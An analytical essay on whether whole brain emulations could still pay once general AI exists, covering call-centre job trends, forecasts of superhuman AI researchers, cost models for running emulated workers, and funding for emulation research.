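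Copies of executives can be even more limited. In May 2025, the chief executives of the payments company Klarna and the video-call company Zoom used AI avatars to present part of their quarterly results. An avatar that reads a prepared script copies a person's face and voice but makes no decisions.

### What has happened to call-centre jobs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). So far, employment has fallen by much less. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

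The decline in call-centre employment is small but unusual. In Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, the number of workers was lower than a year earlier in only eight, all in the last two years, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment. After the launch of ChatGPT, it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing.

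That comparison makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation. It can't rule out causes that affect only call centres, such as customers preferring to sort out problems on a website. It also can't distinguish an AI system that answers calls alone from an assistant that lets nine agents do the work of ten.

By contrast, the Philippine contact-centre industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%. That brought the total to 1.68 million, a figure that *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes to the industry's own association. South Africa's outsourcing industry reported 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, according to *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

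Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total covers call centres and other outsourced office work, and employment can grow in one country while it shrinks worldwide. AI may also help move jobs abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune in May 2026 that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. A company might therefore close a call centre in Ohio and open a smaller one in Manila.

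Growth also doesn't rule out that AI has replaced some workers. Companies might have hired even more people without AI, as the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that Philippine outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows. This would be expected if each worker were producing more, but Punongbayan notes that proposed US restrictions on foreign call centres could also discourage hiring.

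Young workers may be affected first. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of US payroll data through June 2026, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs. Employers had mostly hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. If AI handles the cracked windscreen claims that new claims handlers learn on, the insurer will have to find another way to train people for fire and flood claims.

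### Forecasts for general AI

Two groups of forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about when general AI will do the rest of this work. The AI Futures Project gives the earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. An AI company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

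These forecasts changed quickly. As recently as August, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress due to AI is then

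1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting this forward. If the recent pace continues in a straight line, the AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to futures that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

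Before METR published its assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. Either progress has been remarkably fast or the estimate is too high. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence that METR found most useful. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

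The later dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June, gives the panel's forecasts for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

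The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. The panel's AI must be commercially available, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. It must also master every occupation, while a superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding in most respects, and Lifland and colleagues think AI that can do so could arrive within about a year.

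Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but the panel also answered before agents at OpenAI reached their October success rates. The panel's dates now look too late, even if 2027 proves too early.

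Both forecasts contradict Hanson's scenario, in which emulations come first. Even 2050 is close to Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation and well before the median date in Sandberg's model.

### Whether imitations came first

Imitations of individuals have arrived before whole brain emulations. In chess, they also arrived before today's general AI, since researchers built models of individual players in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. But those models predicted moves for a study and weren't used to do anyone's job. In paid work, general AI has largely taken the place that narrow imitations might have filled, and copies of individuals have become a small addition built on top of it.

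General AI is partly an imitation, because it learns from text that people wrote, and training on recordings of office workers will make it more of one. But the training combines so many people that the result is not a copy of any one of them. Developers also train models by letting them practise and rewarding success, which can take their abilities beyond anything in the human examples. This difference affects who has something to sell. If insurers wanted copies of the best handler, her files would be valuable because they were hers, whereas in a general model's training data they are one handler's files among thousands.

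The economics of software also favors general AI over imitations of individual workers. A developer can sell one general model to every insurer and improve it for all of them at once, but an imitation of one claims handler has perhaps one customer, and somebody has to update it as policies change and as she changes her mind.

The personal layer is worth more when other people care who makes the decision. A lawyer who has negotiated with the handler for ten years may accept an offer from her that he would refuse from a stranger, because he knows she doesn't bluff. A general model can learn her usual offers from the files and write in her style, but it can't acquire her reputation that way. The lawyer may not trust a copy of her either.

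## Whether a full emulation would still pay

If an emulation of the claims handler first works in the late 2040s, AI will have had two more decades to learn her job. The insurer would pay for the emulation only if it did some part of the work better or more cheaply than both living handlers and general AI.

### The cost of an hour's work

Suppose a project spends F before its first copy starts work. It then runs N copies, each of which does H hours of work, counted as the copy experiences them. The computers for one copy cost c per hour on the clock, and the copy thinks at s times human speed. An hour of work costs

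F/(N × H) + c/s

The cost of an hour of an emulation's work has two parts. The first is a share of the cost of research and scanning, which is spread over all the hours that the copies work. The second is the cost of computing. A copy running at five times human speed does five hours of work for each hour of computer rent.

For the second part, the memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent. At $2 an hour for each chip, c is $40,000. The memo allows for speeds between one and about five times a human's, so computing costs $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of work. A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

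If the project costs $10 billion and 1,000 copies each work 20,000 hours, or about ten years full-time, the project adds $500 to the cost of each hour worked. That brings the total to between $8,500 and $40,500 an hour.

Running the copies would cost between $160 billion and $800 billion, so the $10 billion for research is at most about 6% of the total. A charity that paid for all the research would hardly change whether an insurer could afford the result. The assumption of 1,000 copies is generous, because running them all at once would take 20 million chips, about half of what the memo projects for the whole world at the end of 2026.

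Computing at $500 an hour already costs more than a senior worker, so the fixed cost would matter more if computing were cheap. Selling two billion hours of work would bring the fixed cost down to $5 an hour, but that would take 100,000 copies, equal to about a quarter of all US jobs in the claims handler's group of occupations. An emulation project would do best with a good worker in a common job, because it would have to charge far more for an expert whom only a few clients need.

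The formula leaves out rest and pay. If a copy works eight hours of every 24 it experiences and the computers run throughout, each hour of work costs three times as much. Its owner could avoid this by starting every shift from the same rested copy, but the copy would remember nothing of the previous day. A law that entitled emulations to an hour of free time for each hour worked would double the running cost. Such a law is conceivable. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety presented emulations as an easy case for moral concern because they are so similar to people.

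### Memory, neurons and chips

Most of the $40,000 pays for memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computers have to keep the current state of each one in memory. At 20 bytes each, that comes to 3.4 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 42,500 H100s. The memo's lower figure of 20,000 depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown to be possible in a detailed brain simulation.

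| Synapses deleted | Chips | Computing cost per clock hour | Computing cost per hour of work | Multiple of a $200 worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000–80,000 | 80–400 |
| A moderate share | 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000–40,000 | 40–200 |
| A large share | 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000–20,000 | 20–100 |

The real cost could be much higher. Schons has suggested that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. If each synapse took 200 bytes and engineers could delete none, one emulation would occupy 425,000 chips and cost $850,000 an hour.

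A simpler neuron model would save little money unless the computers could also store less about each synapse. The memo assumes Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second and need 400,000 to a million chips. But neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all those updates would happen when no signal had arrived. The memo estimates that updating a synapse only when a signal reached it would speed up the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50. The emulation would then need its chips mainly for their memory.

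Nobody has run such a program at the scale of a human brain. At the same chip price, an hour of brain time in the Fudan simulation costs more than 80 times the memo's central figure, even though that simulation is less detailed. The memo's estimate therefore depends on a large improvement in software. Communication between chips could also cost more than expected. Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant told the workshop that estimates often overlook it, and that networking equipment cost about $10 for each gigabit per second. He still thought a circuit-level simulation might be easier than people assume.

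Chips rented for their memory have calculating power to spare, so an emulation can think faster at almost no extra cost. The neurons limit how much faster, because the computers have to solve the neurons' equations again for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each of these steps and need about 11 for the neurons. At ten times human speed they would have only 10, so an emulation on this hardware could not reach the much higher speeds that Hanson expects.

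Chip prices are the easiest of these assumptions to change. Part of the $2 pays for circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, which AI models need and brain simulations can't use. A chip with more memory and none of those circuits might be better value, but a manufacturer would have to design it before it had any customers.

### When computing gets cheaper

If the cost of computing halves every two years, a g-fold gap takes 2 × log₂ g years to close. For the senior worker, a 40-fold gap would close in about 11 years and a 200-fold gap in about 15, so an emulation's computing would fall to $200 an hour between 2037 and 2042. The claims handler's group earns about $37.50 an hour, and the computing would fall to that level between 2042 and 2047. Both ranges end before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

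If programmers achieve the savings the memo assumes, the computing for an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $4 and $20 by 2048, compared with about $1,600 on the Fudan simulation's figures. Whether an emulation could undercut living people by then therefore depends mostly on those savings.

The insurer could also use AI, which runs on the same chips. According to the memo, one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, which together cost $16 to $32 an hour. The 20,000 chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 such copies. When chip prices halve, both costs halve, so the emulation remains 250 to 2,500 times as expensive. Even if future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 of them.

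A model and a person don't get the same work done in an hour, so comparing their hourly costs can mislead. The comparison makes an emulation look worse than it is for jobs that models do badly, and much better than it is for writing. A leading model can produce a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person might need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

The efficiency gap between emulations and AI models may well be permanent. The brain evolved to run on slow, wet parts and little energy, and much of what it does has no use in an office. A faithful copy would keep both the design suited to those limits and the functions that office work doesn't need. Distillation might remove some of this waste, but AI developers would be making their own models more efficient at the same time.

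Jacob Cannell of Vast.ai argued at the Foresight Institute's workshop that an emulation has to cost no more in total than artificial general intelligence. He divided this cost into scanning, imaging and running, and concentrated on imaging, which he compared with the cost of training an AI. This comparison is more favorable to emulation than the memo's because it sets one large initial expense against another.

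Equal initial expenses would not be enough to make emulation competitive, however. Suppose that the brain scan and the AI's training each cost $10 billion. If customers use the AI for 20 billion hours, its training adds 50 cents to the cost of each hour, while the scan adds $500 to each hour worked by the 1,000 emulations. To sell legal work as well, an emulation project would have to scan a lawyer or pay to send the copy of the claims handler to law school.

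### Jobs that AI leaves over

Cannell's condition applies only where AI can do the same work. In a job that AI does badly, an emulation only has to beat the best available substitute, which may be a living person. Hanson's defence of his scenario depends on there being many such jobs.

In a blog post written after *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers why some inventions replace their predecessors almost completely and others don't. Asphalt roads carry nearly all traffic, though many gravel roads remain. But people still walk and build with wood, even though they have cars and steel. He thinks the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is relative to how much that advantage varies between uses. Because mental work varies enormously, he expects computers to take it over task by task, as machines have done with physical work.

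Hanson accepts that computers have an advantage almost everywhere because their hardware improves while the brain's does not. Emulation would end that advantage by running human minds on the same hardware. He expects emulations to take back many jobs that people had recently lost to computers, and to keep some of them for a long time. He also thinks the brain's software is unusually well integrated, so matching it at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments in artificial software.

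Emulations perform most of the work in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, but he argues in the post that his scenario would still be quite relevant if they earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. He put the chance that the book is a useful guide at 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds. He was still presenting the book in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. Suppose AI is typically 1,000 times cheaper than an emulation for work of the same quality, but this advantage varies between jobs. If the logarithm of the advantage follows a bell curve, the share of jobs in which the emulation is cheaper depends on the typical advantage and the spread. A spread of ten means that in about two-thirds of jobs the advantage is between a tenth of and ten times the typical figure.

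| AI's typical cost advantage | Jobs won by emulations, spread of 10 | Jobs won by emulations, spread of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 7% |

With a typical advantage of 1,000, emulations would win 10% of jobs only if the spread were more than 200. If the typical gap is as large as the memo suggests, Hanson may therefore be wrong about the 10% even if he is right that mental work is extremely varied. Emulations would also compete with people who had lost their jobs to AI and were looking for work in the remaining occupations, which would push down the wages emulations could earn there.

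Hanson's post also depends on his view that no single team will invent an AI that can suddenly do nearly all mental work, an idea he called "pretty crazy". General AI did not arrive in quite that way, since several companies developed it over many years. But a single model is now used in a great many occupations, and improving it often makes it better in many of them at once, so the variety of human work protects emulations less than Hanson expected.

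His claim that automation proceeds by tasks still has support. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes AI as ready to take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not whole jobs. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the spread of a technology into four phases. The last, in which work is restructured around the technology, takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. On that view, many people could still have jobs when the first emulation works. But companies that need decades to reorganise around AI would probably be slow to reorganise around emulations too.

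Furman once ran the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of about 35 people who advise the US president. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he writes that he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. An emulated economist would compete for those ten leftover jobs, and there are already more than ten excellent economists.

Furman is also concerned about people who learn by doing the work that AI would take over. If employers stop training beginners, experienced people may become scarce, and an emulation of one would be worth more. For example, after AI has priced all the cracked windscreens for 20 years, few living claims handlers may know how to investigate a suspicious fire. An emulation of someone who did know would be valuable, unless AI had also learned to investigate fires by then.

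### Improving the copy

Employers might not want a faithful copy even if they could afford one. In 2014 a commenter in Grace's reading group argued that employers would quickly demand emulations with abilities that no human has. Most people forget a twelve-digit number within five minutes, and an employer who could design a worker's mind would have no reason to keep that limit. An emulated accountant would not need simulated fingers or a simulated keyboard. Employers would also want to remove the need for sleep and pay, wandering attention, and the tendency to take offence at rude customers. The commenter thought that after enough of these changes the worker would no longer be human in any useful sense.

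Grace agreed that employers would make many such changes but doubted that they would matter so much. Better memory and new ways to communicate seemed to her little more extreme than "the pencil, the telephone and coffee". She also pointed out that some changes are far harder than others. Connecting an emulation to a machine might be easier than giving it a robot body, but she could not see how having an emulation would let anyone create a worker who never loses focus.

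The commenter replied with a longer list, which included a mind that feels pain or pleasure largely on command and has a hundred versions of itself, each trained in a different speciality. Such a mind would be a stranger colleague than a person with a telephone, but Grace's distinction still applies. Engineers could give the claims handler's copy a perfect record of every conversation by attaching a database, without knowing how her memory works. To stop the copy from getting bored, they would have to know what to change in the brain itself.

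Engineers who knew that much could probably build brain-like AI, which would not need a copy of anyone. Engineers might instead use trial and error, making small random changes to many copies and keeping the best. At today's prices, testing 1,000 versions for one 40-hour week at human speed would cost $1.6 billion, and a week may be too short to reveal a change that slowly drives the copy mad.

A 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that emulations are redesigned. It predicts that employers would choose robot-like people to copy in the first place, so emulations would differ only modestly from other AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell emulations, because the more an emulated worker resembles an AI, the easier it is to replace with an actual AI that costs a thousandth as much. If a claimant whose house has burned down wants to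 talk to a human being, the insurer has a reason to leave the claims handler's copy unaltered, but it has an equally good reason to employ a living handler.

### Reasons other than wages

Cannell named two motives for emulation, labour and the wish to go on living. AI does not compete with emulation for the second, because someone who is dying and wants to survive as an emulation will not accept a general model instead, however well it works. Such a person also has less reason to object that scanning destroys the brain, since they are about to lose it anyway.

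Surviving as an emulation that runs continuously at human speed would at first cost about $350 million a year, by the memo's central estimate. If computing costs halve every two years, the price would fall to about $170,000 a year by 2048 and below $3,000 by 2060. A customer who could not afford to run continuously could be paused and run for one month a year.

The customer would need a high-fidelity emulation with update rules good enough to last for years. She would also have to believe that the copy was her. One participant in the reading group accepted a sufficiently detailed emulation as the same person. Another objected that philosophers such as Derek Parfit, who spent much of his career on personal identity, thought the question was less simple.

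Scientists and doctors would have other uses for an emulation, most of which don't require it to be cheap or fast. A hundred hours of brain time at $40,000 an hour would cost $4 million, which a large research programme could pay long before any employer could afford to run an emulation as a permanent worker. One group at the workshop proposed a model of the brain that would include glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, and that researchers would use to identify possible causes and treatments for disease. The group estimated that a preliminary attempt would cost $3 million and that the complete model would take 50 years. But much of the medical benefit could come from emulated animals or models of single brain regions. Experiments on a complete emulated person would raise many of the same questions of consent as experiments on anyone else.

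The workshop's organisers were mainly interested in safety. They hoped that software based directly on human brains would share human values, and that enough of it might reduce the danger from other AI. The memo on emulation and the AI transition gives three reasons for doubt: emulations would probably arrive too late, living people with AI tools could do much of the same supervision, and a slightly faulty emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. The case for emulation is strongest if governments have stopped the development of more powerful AI. The memo estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would allow such a pause, or 1% overall. A long pause might also revive the market for emulated workers, because AI, their main competitor, would have stopped improving.

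Some buyers might want one particular person's judgement. A family firm, for example, could want its founder to keep making decisions after her death. The fixed cost is a serious obstacle because the firm would have little use for a thousand copies of her, and so could not spread the cost widely. If scanning one more brain cost $1 billion after the research was finished, and a single copy worked 20,000 hours, the scan alone would add $50,000 to each hour. A digital twin trained on her letters would cost almost nothing compared with that, but it would be least reliable in situations unlike any she had faced, which is when the firm would most want to consult her. A firm that cared only about routine decisions would have no reason to pay more for an emulation.

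### Money for the research

Emulation was poorly funded even before AI began to compete for its customers. According to the memo, funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and fewer than 500 people work on it. AI receives hundreds of billions. At the Foresight Institute's workshop, the three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Participants blamed the lack of money partly on funders' preference for short-term goals and partly on neuroscientists, many of whom regard emulation as science fiction.

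Hanson expected the wages that emulations could earn to attract investors even if success was unlikely. If the payoff is $10 trillion, a 1% chance of success is worth $100 billion. If AI takes 99% of the work that emulations would have done, the payoff falls to $100 billion and the same 1% chance is worth $1 billion. An investor who must wait 20 years and wants a 10% annual return should then pay only about $150 million for that chance. Automating work early with AI therefore removes most of the commercial reason to start on full emulation.

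General AI has this effect much more than imitations of individuals do. A twin that answers a claims handler's email does not take away many trillions of dollars in wages. Imitations could, however, satisfy part of the demand for survival. Relatives who want to hear a familiar voice may settle for a cheaper imitation, as Martin hoped his son would in *Zendegi*, but the person who is dying is less likely to.

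Funders who expect powerful AI soon have another reason to wait. The memo estimates that everything the emulation field does before such AI arrives will shorten the remaining work by about two months if it arrives in ten years, and by about two weeks if it arrives in three. A $100 million donation would shorten it by roughly a week in either case, since AI scientists could redo most of the earlier research quickly.

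Those scientists could also bring emulation forward. The memo suggests that with superintelligent AI, researchers might need three to twelve months to work out how neurons change, two to four months to test the method on mice and another two to four to scan a person. Each step must follow the one before, and living neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, whoever designs the experiment. The sequence would take at least six months, more likely over a year, and cost around $10 billion in equipment. Without such help, Schons's optimistic schedule takes about 20 years.

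Imitation systems could make a smaller contribution by helping to test emulations. Researchers who emulate a particular person will need to check whether the result behaves as she would have. Ten years of the handler's files would provide thousands of decisions for this test. Researchers could train a twin on some of them, then see whether the emulation predicts the rest better than the twin does. If a $10 billion copy of her brain did no better, the insurer would have no reason to hire it, and she could reasonably doubt that it was her.
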